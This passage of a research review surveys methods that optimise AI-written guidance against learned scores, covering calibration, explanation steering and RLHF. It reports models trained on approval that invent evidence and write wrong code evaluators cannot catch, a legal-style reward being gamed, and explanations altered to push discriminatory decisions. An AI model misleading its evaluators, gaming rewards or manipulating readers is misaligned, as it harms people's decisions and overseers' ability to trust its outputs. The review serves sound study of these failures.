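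Only the second stage used the learned score, so the last two columns are the better test of it. On TriviaQA with Claude reading, the first stage accounted for about four fifths of the fall in calibration error, measured from a version of Llama fine-tuned on ordinary paragraphs. The second stage reduced the error from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy by 3.8 points. With people reading, it reduced the error from 0.163 to 0.116 and raised accuracy by 2.7 points, improvements about 80% and 70% as large as those with Claude. The improvements with people are also less certain, because the 95% intervals for calibration error before and after the second stage (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145) overlap slightly, and those for accuracy overlap a great deal.

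Neither comparison measures how much of a gain in the surrogate's score carried over to Claude or to people, because Band and colleagues used that score to choose versions but did not publish its values alongside the results. The surrogate learned to imitate Claude, and the published figures compare Claude with people.

The human test was also easier than a real decision. Each crowdworker saw a question, its correct answer and a paragraph, then reported the confidence attached to the paragraph's leading answer and whether that answer was correct. The instructions were to read the paragraph literally and ignore background knowledge. The accuracy in the first row therefore measures how often the text's answers were correct, as people understood them, and doesn't reflect the mistakes people make by trusting a text too much or doubting a correct one.

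Selecting the crowdworkers probably also brought their readings closer to Claude's. Of 117 candidates, 32 passed a first test, and the best 15 on a second test did the main task. The researchers then removed five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply and discarded their labels. Even so, people's confidence ratings for the fully trained generator correlated at only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between one person and another on a small subset. The overall calibration errors could still be similar because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel when forecasts are grouped.

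The other four tests had no human readers. Calibration improved on science questions but remained poor on biomedical ones. The remaining error on the biomedical questions is probably all overconfidence, in which case Claude's average confidence after reading was about 73%, while the text was right 39% of the time. In one published example, the generator gave a probability of 70% to a wrong answer about cell biology and 10% to the right one.

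For the biographies, a task absent from training, Claude split each text into separate claims, checked them against Wikipedia and assigned each a probability. A table from an earlier human study helped it interpret words such as "likely" (75%). The second stage improved accuracy and calibration, but even the first-stage generator was more accurate than the factuality baseline. Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than a claim about which team he joined in which year, but it tells the reader less. Such vagueness would have lowered the reward on the trivia questions, where the reader needed a specific answer.

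### CalibRAG: choosing what the writer reads

A learned forecast can also improve guidance without further training of the generator. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) applies one to systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. Search software ranks documents by relevance, but a relevant document may still lead to a wrong decision. For example, one search for the first US president to be impeached returned a passage about Richard Nixon, who resigned before the House could vote on impeaching him.

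Their system, CalibRAG, retrieves 20 documents. For each one, a surrogate predicts the probability that a user will decide correctly after reading guidance based on it. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, writes guidance from the document with the highest forecast, and the user sees both the guidance and the forecast. In one variant, if the forecast is below 50%, the system rewords the query and searches once more.

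The simulated user is another copy of Llama 3.1 8B. To create training data, it answered each question ten times from guidance based on one document, and the share of correct answers became the label. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked the answers. The surrogate learned from these labels by minimising cross-entropy, which amounts to maximising a log reward like the one above. Jang and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the user's answers are, and treated it as a stand-in for traits such as risk tolerance and urgency. The analogy is loose, because cautious and bold people differ in more than how randomly they answer.

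In the later version of the paper, CalibRAG had higher accuracy and lower calibration error than four methods in which a model rates its own answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it reached 46.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.031, while the most accurate of the four reached 41.5% with an error of 0.437. On PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, CalibRAG's accuracy was 62.2%, against at most 47.1% for the other four, but its calibration error was 0.225, much higher than on Natural Questions. The advantage persisted when other language models played the user.

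Results on WebQA, another question set, help separate the choice of document from the quality of the forecast. The comparison on WebQA is with a model that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned to rate its own confidence from 0 to 10.

| Source of the confidence | Document used | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rating | First search result | 36.0% | 0.193 |
| Model's own rating | Highest rating | 42.4% | 0.208 |
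| CalibRAG's forecast | First search result | 42.0% | 0.078 |
| CalibRAG's forecast | Highest forecast | 43.8% | 0.057 |

When both systems chose their documents, accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, but the calibration error was nearly four times as large with the model's own ratings. The learned forecast was therefore useful mostly for showing users how far to trust the guidance. On Natural Questions with keyword search, a variant of CalibRAG that predicted a distribution over ranges of correctness instead of a single probability raised accuracy from 42.7% to 46.2% but more than doubled the calibration error, from 0.060 to 0.140. Accuracy can rise while calibration worsens because choosing a document requires only a good ranking, which a badly calibrated score can provide.

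An earlier version of the paper tested document selection alone by hiding the forecast from the simulated user. Average accuracy over four question sets was 37.2% with the first search result, 38.9% after a standard model re-ranked the documents by relevance, and 44.1% with CalibRAG. This supports predicting decisions instead of relevance, though CalibRAG's surrogate had also trained on question-answering data that the standard model had not seen. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the standard model on their data, it became less accurate, which they attributed to difficulties in training it.

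Showing users the forecast can change the decision it is meant to predict, and the training labels came from users who saw only the guidance. In one example, CalibRAG gave a 21% chance of a correct decision about the current year in the Jewish calendar, and the simulated user saw this low figure and declined to answer. Declining was sensible, but if it counts as a failure to answer correctly, the low forecast helped cause the failure it predicted.

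In a small human check described in the earlier version, ten people each answered ten questions using the guidance and the displayed confidence, and their answers agreed with the simulated user's 81% of the time on average, though the later version's checklist states that the work involved no research with human subjects. The check measured agreement with a model rather than accuracy, and nobody compared people's decisions with and without CalibRAG. The results therefore show that the method helps language models answer questions, but not whether it helps people make decisions.

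### Choosing a text or training the writer

CalibRAG optimises against its surrogate much less strongly than decision-based reinforcement learning does. It picks one of 20 existing documents, and the surrogate was trained on documents retrieved in the same way. The generator is not trained on the score, so it cannot learn to produce wording that the surrogate misjudges. Selection can still favour documents whose scores are too high by chance, as in best-of-n, but calibration was no worse after selection than before. This is partly to be expected, because a surrogate fitted to predict the probability of success already lowers its estimate when the evidence is weak, unlike a score made of true quality plus random error.

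The search results limit how much choosing among documents can help. If none of the 20 documents contains the answer, the best CalibRAG can do is report a low forecast. In tests with different numbers of documents, accuracy rose as the number increased to 20 and gained little beyond 40. The surrogate also makes its forecast before the generator writes anything, which saves computing but means it cannot detect when the generator misreports a good document.

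Training changes what the generator can write. Llama 2 rarely expressed degrees of uncertainty before Band and colleagues trained it, so choosing among its ordinary paragraphs would have produced little guidance of that kind. A trained generator also needs less computation per use, because it writes one paragraph and nothing has to be scored. Jang and colleagues object that training requires fine-tuning three language models and using a reinforcement learning method known to be unstable. Training also gives the generator thousands of chances to learn to exploit the surrogate's mistakes. When the candidates already include a good enough text, choosing among them seems a safer use of a learned score than training.

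### Calibration without a surrogate reader

Some later methods calibrate language models without a reader. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues in which a model gives an answer and states its confidence. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The Brier score is also strictly proper. A reward for correctness alone gives a wrong answer the same score whether it was confident or a cautious guess, so it can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

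RLCR needs no learned model to interpret the confidence, so training has one less thing to exploit. But it calibrates the model's stated number for its own answer, whereas Band and colleagues wanted readers to form good forecasts from a paragraph of many claims. The two parts of the reward can also conflict, so DCPO, another 2026 method, trains the words that work out an answer separately from those that state the confidence.

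Calibration also does not guarantee that a text serves its reader. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds, among forecasts calibrated for the decisions people will base on them, those that best serve the sender. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill, and a doctor treats anyone whose probability of illness is at least 50%. A drug company that knows who is ill could report 50% for 60 patients, including all 30 who are ill, and 0% for the rest. The doctor would then treat 60 people instead of 30. These forecasts have zero calibration error, as would an honest report of 100% for each ill patient and 0% for everyone else. But the average log reward is 0 per patient for the honest report and −0.42 for the company's forecasts. A developer who instead rewards calibration together with another goal, such as sales, loses the protection the log reward gives.

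None of this replaces a model of how people respond to a text. Shu and colleagues also used a surrogate reader in training, but they fitted it to people's recorded decisions, whereas Band and colleagues had used Claude's readings.

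## Explanations chosen by a model of how people respond

Shu and colleagues use a model fitted to recorded decisions to train a generator, but software can also use such a model to choose or alter the explanation for each case as it comes up. A developer first sets a target, which is the decision the reader should make. The fitted model, called a behaviour model, estimates how likely the reader is to make that decision after seeing a given explanation, and the software looks for an explanation with a high estimate. The behaviour model is the surrogate here, and its estimate is the score.

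Decisions then improve only if the behaviour model predicts people well enough to move them and the target is right more often than the decisions they would otherwise make. Fairly crude behaviour models have often been accurate enough to move people. How often the target is right depends on how the developer sets it, and a better behaviour model does not change that.

### Working backwards from a decision

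Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people making decisions with an AI system's recommendation. The four tasks were to judge whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a passage is biased, and whether a passage is toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that gave each feature of the case (such as age, occupation or a word in the passage) a number for how far it pushed the AI towards its answer. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such numbers.

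To fit the behaviour models, Li and Yin recruited 272 people online, who made 15 decisions each. Some saw explanations with some numbers randomly hidden or amplified, so that the models would learn from a wider range of explanations. For each task, a small neural network learned to predict the decision from the features x, the AI's recommendation y_m (coded as 1 or −1), the explanation e, and the product of each feature and its number in the explanation.

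The software then searches for a new explanation e′ that makes the target decision ŷ likely. It starts from random numbers between −1 and 1 and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce

$$-\log P(\hat y \mid x, y_m, e') \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr)\neq y_m\Bigr]$$

The first term is small when the behaviour model predicts that the reader will choose the target. The second is a small penalty for numbers that, taken together, contradict the AI's recommendation. The search stops after 100 steps, or sooner if the first term falls below 0.1, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 90%. The search never queries the AI system, so the reader sees numbers that are chosen for their effect and may have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer.

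### One method, two targets

Li and Yin tried a helpful target, which combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what people would decide unaided, and a discriminatory target, which depended only on group. For example, the discriminatory target was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. The tests had 1,189 participants. The table compares the altered explanations with those from LIME and SHAP. Fairness is measured by the gap between groups in the rate of false positives or false negatives.

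| Task | Decisions the behaviour model predicted correctly | Accuracy with the helpful target | Fairness with the discriminatory target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 74% | Higher | Worse (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 79% | Higher | Worse (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 65% | Higher | Worse (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | 76% | No significant change | Possibly worse (p < 0.1) |

Li and Yin show the sizes of these effects only in bar charts and base their conclusions on significance tests. The fairness results are also more mixed than the last column suggests, because the gap in false positives widened for three of the tasks and the gap in false negatives widened for biased text. The researchers recruited the helpful-target group separately, so its higher accuracy could partly reflect who took part, although they adjusted for education, trust in AI and other characteristics. Accuracy on toxic text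 had little room to improve, since people given LIME or SHAP explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

The behaviour model for biased text was the worst at predicting decisions, yet the explanations chosen with it moved people towards both targets. A model's overall predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can be used to choose explanations that influence people. If people accept the AI's recommendation three times out of four, a model that ignores the explanation can predict 75% of decisions, but it can't be used to tell which explanation would change anyone's mind. A model can also predict many decisions wrongly and still be right about which way a change in the explanation pushes people. Only an experiment with new readers can show whether it is right about that.

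The helpful target's accuracy limited how much anyone could gain. On the income cases used for testing, the target was right 76% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone and an estimated 61% for people alone. On the reoffending cases, the figures were 61%, 58% and 54%. Someone who always chose the target would therefore do only three percentage points better on these two tasks than someone who always accepted the AI's recommendation, and no better on toxic text.

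### What readers noticed

After the tests, participants rated qualities such as the explanations' usefulness and transparency, and their own trust in the AI. Altered and ordinary explanations mostly got similar ratings, whichever target the researchers had used. One exception was toxic text, where people trusted the AI less after seeing the discriminatory explanations than after seeing LIME's.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. The ratings test this only indirectly, because the survey did not ask whether anything looked wrong and each person saw only one kind of explanation. Still, a developer who relied on the ratings could hardly have told explanations that improved decisions from those that made decisions less fair. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found something similar without a behaviour model in *When AI Persuades*. More than 200 participants reported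 nearly identical trust in ordinary explanations and in persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

### When it helps to follow the AI

A simpler choice of target is the AI's own answer. Suppose a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and steering makes the person adopt the AI's answer in a share s of cases, chosen without regard to who is right. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{accuracy before} &= h\\ \text{accuracy after} &= (1-s)\,h + s\,a = h + s\,(a-h)\end{aligned}$$

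With h = 60% and s = 40%, an AI that is right 75% of the time raises accuracy to 66%, and one that is right 45% of the time lowers it to 54%. In the second case, a behaviour model that was better at influencing people would increase s and lower accuracy further.

People may be harder to steer when the AI is wrong, which changes the break-even point. Suppose that only the AI is right in 20% of cases and only the person is right in 35%, as could happen with the 45% AI. Steering then helps if it succeeds more than 1.75 times as often in the first group as in the second (35/20). An explanation that exposes weak reasoning might achieve this, but there is no reason to expect it from one chosen purely to win agreement.

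The choice of which effect to measure therefore matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference in people's average accuracy with and without it. By this definition, an explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often has no value unless it also makes them more accurate.

### X-Selector

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024), Fukuchi and Yamada steered people towards an AI's suggestion in a stock-trading game. Participants started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 virtual days. Each day they saw a price chart and an AI forecast that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The system could show any combination of nine explanations (three images highlighting parts of the chart and six sentences written by GPT-4V),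 which gave 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations.

Their system, X-Selector, has a behaviour model that predicts how many shares the user will buy or sell after seeing each combination. A separate model, trained to increase the value of the portfolio, suggests an order based on the forecast, but the user never sees this suggestion. X-Selector shows the combination whose predicted order is closest to the suggested one. For example, if the suggestion is to buy 300 shares, and the user would probably buy 100 after seeing one combination and 250 after seeing another, it shows the second.

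Fukuchi and Yamada compared X-Selector with showing all nine explanations and with showing only those for the AI's most likely forecast, over two periods. The AI's forecasts were right 75.0% of the time in the first period and 33.3% in the second, which is no better than guessing among three outcomes.

| | Forecasts 75.0% right | Forecasts 33.3% right |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the task with X-Selector | 39 | 35 |
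| Did their orders follow the suggestions more closely? | Yes | No |
| Value of their portfolios | Generally higher than with either alternative | Lower than with all nine explanations, similar to the other alternative |

The calculation would lead one to expect this pattern, but the low-accuracy result doesn't test it. X-Selector failed to move people in that period, so the result doesn't show what happens when it steers them towards a bad suggestion. Fukuchi and Yamada think participants may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and stopped following it. If so, their caution kept them from being steered but didn't make them better traders. How closely a person followed the suggestions had almost no relation to how much money they ended up with (correlation 0.048).

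The evidence for the high-accuracy period is also weak. Fukuchi and Yamada report no significance tests, and their comparison groups came from an earlier experiment. The two periods differed in share price movements as well as forecast accuracy. The behaviour model's predictions correlated with real orders at 0.43, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. The model also took the date as an input, so it would need new data before it could be used for other days.

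### A second test of steering, with written analyses

A related experiment with written text has since supported Li and Yin's main result. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Li, Yin and three colleagues returned to the income and reoffending tasks and had GPT-4 write a short analysis of how each feature might have contributed to the AI's recommendation. Showing people these analyses, all together or one at a time in random order, did not significantly change their accuracy.

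The researchers then fitted a behaviour model to the decisions of the 85 people who had seen the analyses one at a time. The model estimates the reader's state of mind and updates the estimate after each analysis, according to whether the reader agreed. Software uses this estimate to pick the next analysis, and stops when no further analysis is predicted to make the target decision more likely. As before, the target combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of people's unaided decisions.

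The test used 844 new participants and cases that had played no part in fitting the model. In both tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the chosen analyses than with analyses shown in random order or ranked by feature importance. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Compared with seeing only the AI's recommendation, however, seeing the chosen analyses made people significantly more accurate only for income, so the experiment does not establish that the analyses help people predict reoffending more accurately.

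The published data on the analyses people saw make it possible to examine the direction of the steering separately from the steering itself. The table gives the percentage of those analyses that supported the AI's recommendation.

| Task | Target agreed with the AI | Target disagreed with the AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 11% | 51% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 69% | 15% | 50% | 37% |

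For reoffending, the share was 54 points higher when the target agreed with the AI than when it disagreed, but only 13 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The software selected evidence for the target quite consistently, but the target was only loosely related to what the defendant later did. A larger set of recorded decisions might widen the 54-point gap, but widening the 13-point gap would require a better way to judge when the AI is wrong.

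Li and colleagues recommend checking the target with a pilot study. Combining human and AI judgement adds little when both make the same mistakes or when one is far more accurate. If the pilot shows no benefit from combining them, they suggest steering people towards whichever judgement is more accurate. They also warn that setting a harmful target is as easy as setting a helpful one, and that anyone with the interaction data could do it.

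### Selection without a target

A system can also select an explanation without deciding in advance what the reader should conclude. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. Participants first marked the words they considered relevant in a few reviews. A simple model trained on these marks predicted which words people would consider relevant in other reviews, and the system greyed out the AI's highlights on all other words.

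In the first of two studies, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews. Those who received selective explanations had supplied the marks themselves, and they found the AI more useful than did those who saw the original highlights. The effect on accuracy was not significant (p = 0.09), and one version of the method had slightly lower accuracy. Most of the mistakes came from two of the reviews.

The second study, with 161 people, used marks pooled from earlier participants. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and people accepted 31.5% of the AI's wrong answers, down from 44.4%. Unlike in the first study, ratings of usefulness did not change significantly. On the original 20 reviews, accuracy again did not improve. Lai and colleagues attribute the higher ratings in the first study to people having a say in what the AI showed them, which is separate from whether the explanations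 helped.

Accuracy could rise without a target because people's judgements of which words matter contained information the AI lacked. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the words it originally highlighted supported the correct answer, and greying out the irrelevant ones raised this to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share hardly changed (77.7% to 79.2%). Most adults can tell which words make a review negative, but the method might not help readers who know little about the task. Lai and colleagues suggest collecting the marks from experts in such cases.

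The 7.2-point gain would also be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right 85.2% of the time. Their figures imply that selective explanations raised people's accuracy from 55.6% to 68.5% where the AI was wrong, and from 93.6% to 95.1% where it was right. At the AI's normal accuracy, people's overall accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

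## Rewarding approval: answers that persuade without being more correct

People in Li and Yin's experiments rated explanations that improved their decisions about the same as explanations that made their decisions less fair. Chatbot developers nevertheless rely heavily on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model against an approval reward fitted to people's judgements of its answers. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the superficial features that such training exploits.

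Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that after models were trained on human approval, people approved more of their answers and made more mistakes in judging them, though the answers were hardly more correct. This is the clearest case so far of a score rising as human judgement gets worse. However, a later check of the code showed that the question-answering half of the study supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's.

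### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse in RLHF. Correctness, R*, is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers want correctness, but establishing it usually takes experts with unlimited time. The human rating, R^human, is 1 if a person with limited time judges the answer to be right. The training proxy, R^train, is an automatic substitute for the human rating.

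A model that exploits the proxy may produce text that people find absurd. The proxy score then rises but the human rating does not, and people can reject the text. The problem is worse if the proxy has the same weaknesses as the people whose judgments it imitates, because both scores can then rise without the text becoming more correct.

### Questions and programs

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one and argued for it. Evaluators then had three minutes with the passage, the question and the argument to decide which answer was right, which is close to making a decision with guidance.

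The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues used two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B to answer the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write the programs. They trained Llama separately on two approval rewards. They fitted the task-specific reward to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general reward to users' choices between chatbot replies on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

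They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a model, so they used a fixed rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and people's was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

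The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. They had already dropped 20 other recruits for low accuracy, blind agreement with the model, carelessness or cheating. Each judgement about a question paid $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. For programs, pay also depended on stated confidence, from $9 for being certain and right to $1 for being certain and wrong. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but only $2 by admitting doubt. Stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of what the evaluators believed, as Wen and colleagues warn.

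### More approval, worse judgement

Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions or problems in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers evaluators approved, counting only cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

| Task and training proxy | Gain in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
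|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the accuracy of evaluators' decisions about the questions fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, which may have added some errors.

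These figures also show roughly which answers gained the additional approvals. Let C be the share of all answers that are correct and approved, W the share that are wrong and approved, and r the share that are correct. The approval rate is A = C + W, and the error rate is E = W + (r − C). If r stays the same, the changes are

$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta C = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

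Nearly all the additional approval went to wrong answers. For programs, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 14 points and approvals of correct ones did not change. For questions with the general reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approvals of correct ones by 1.0 point. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of correct ones fell by 4.8. Correctness may have risen slightly, but each point of improvement would move only half a point of approval from wrong answers to correct ones.

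The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the result. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every comparison, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. However, the programming result rests on only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is borderline.

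### What the trained models wrote

Llama invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures about the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their logical gaps were harder to spot.

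After RLHF, wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. In one pair of wrong programs, the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later version passed 26.8%, but the evaluator caught the mistake only in the earlier version. This could arise without any intention to deceive, because training rewarded programs that passed simple tests and people checked programs in much the same way.

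Such errors may also be hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on code from the RLHF-trained model.

### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with R* as the reward and tested the results on 160 of the 250 items. Correctness rose this time, so their training software could evidently improve a model given a suitable reward. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the proxies. Most of the increase in persuasive wrong answers must therefore come from what the proxies rewarded, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

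The comparison is less clean for the questions. The correctness reward did not depend on the argument, so it did not train the model to persuade or to explain. The arguments stayed unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. Because "not sure" counted as a rejection, the false-positive rate was lower partly because the arguments were weak, not because they were honest. Evaluators also gained little from the model's better answers if they did not believe them.

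### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering experiments. Neither approval reward received the passage during training, so neither could check answers against it. The generator received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated that too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

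They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the score, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The failure to improve therefore came mainly from the missing text.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. But their paper does not mention this limit, and their own evaluators did have the passage. The measurements of those evaluators are still valid, but the explanation for them changes. If a generator cannot find the right answer and is trained on a reward that cannot recognise it, the generator can improve little except its persuasiveness. The same could happen with guidance if raters compared two descriptions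 of an X-ray without seeing the X-ray.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were more convincing. Even if they were, people might approve fewer wrong answers overall. If people approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment, then at the corrected accuracies, approved wrong answers would fall from about 24% of all answers (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702).

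The programming experiment has milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. This experiment is now the stronger half of the evidence, although its reward came from a fixed rule rather than a learned quality score.

Other limits apply to both halves. More capable generators would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to find. Evaluators with more time might catch more of them. The evaluators were also judging an answer the model had already chosen, whereas guidance can leave the answer open. Leaving it open does not make approval a safe target, since Shu and colleagues' hints recommended no answer and still helped less when trained on preferences than on recorded decisions.

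### A surrogate trained to change minds

Persuasion can also be the stated aim of the optimisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one with the highest score.

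With open models, using the surrogate to choose replies moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. The small Llama 3.1 8B's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. With models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this gain was smaller because these models' replies varied less, so there was less to choose from.

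The surrogate worked as intended. Its developers fitted it to real people's reactions, and the gain held for new people. The problem was that it selected for persuasiveness. Selection by the surrogate led the open models to make more factual claims per conversation, and across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

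### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a much larger fall in accuracy, but this is weaker evidence about approval than it looks. The reward was a weighted count of legal citations, legal jargon and words, with no human ratings or learned model. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B to raise this count and tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

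| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Questions with a usable "yes" or "no" | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Accuracy fell by 43 points because the final answers went missing. The instructions asked for "yes" or "no" at the end, but the software cut every text off at 256 tokens, and the reward favoured longer texts even beyond that limit. Texts grew until they reached the limit, which probably left no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and a test with a higher limit would help settle this. The rise to 65.7% accuracy among answered questions is not evidence of better reasoning, since it is based on about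 35 answers.

The study did not include readers, so it cannot show that legal style misleads anyone. It shows how quickly training can damage a quality that the reward doesn't measure. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps. By then the KL divergence from the original model was only about 0.007, so a penalty on that divergence could have prevented the damage only by stopping training almost immediately.

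### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

Shopping advice is a more realistic test, because a customer can like a recommendation but later be disappointed with the product. In a simulated marketplace described in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased all four measured kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

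Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose delaying the rating until the rater has seen what happened. Let s be the facts that determine how a purchase turns out and U(s) its value to the customer. Ratings given before and after the outcome then correspond to different averages:

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

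Here b is what the rater believes after talking to the chatbot, and P is the distribution from which a separate simulation draws the outcome. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, so a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not. A chatbot that raises the customer's belief that the television has 8K from 50% to 95% raises V_before from 0 to 0.9, even if the television lacks it. Changing this belief does not in itself change V_after, because P does not depend on what the chatbot wrote. The chatbot can still affect V_after by influencing what the customer buys, which is the effect good advice should have.

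In the experiments, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings for training. When the customer gave ratings immediately, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. Both rose when the customer gave ratings after the simulated outcome.

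Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, 100 for each version. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
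| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one led to much better decisions. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, by buying nothing. Their satisfaction before the outcome was not significantly correlated with the value of their decisions (p = 0.47), but it was for customers who used the other chatbot.

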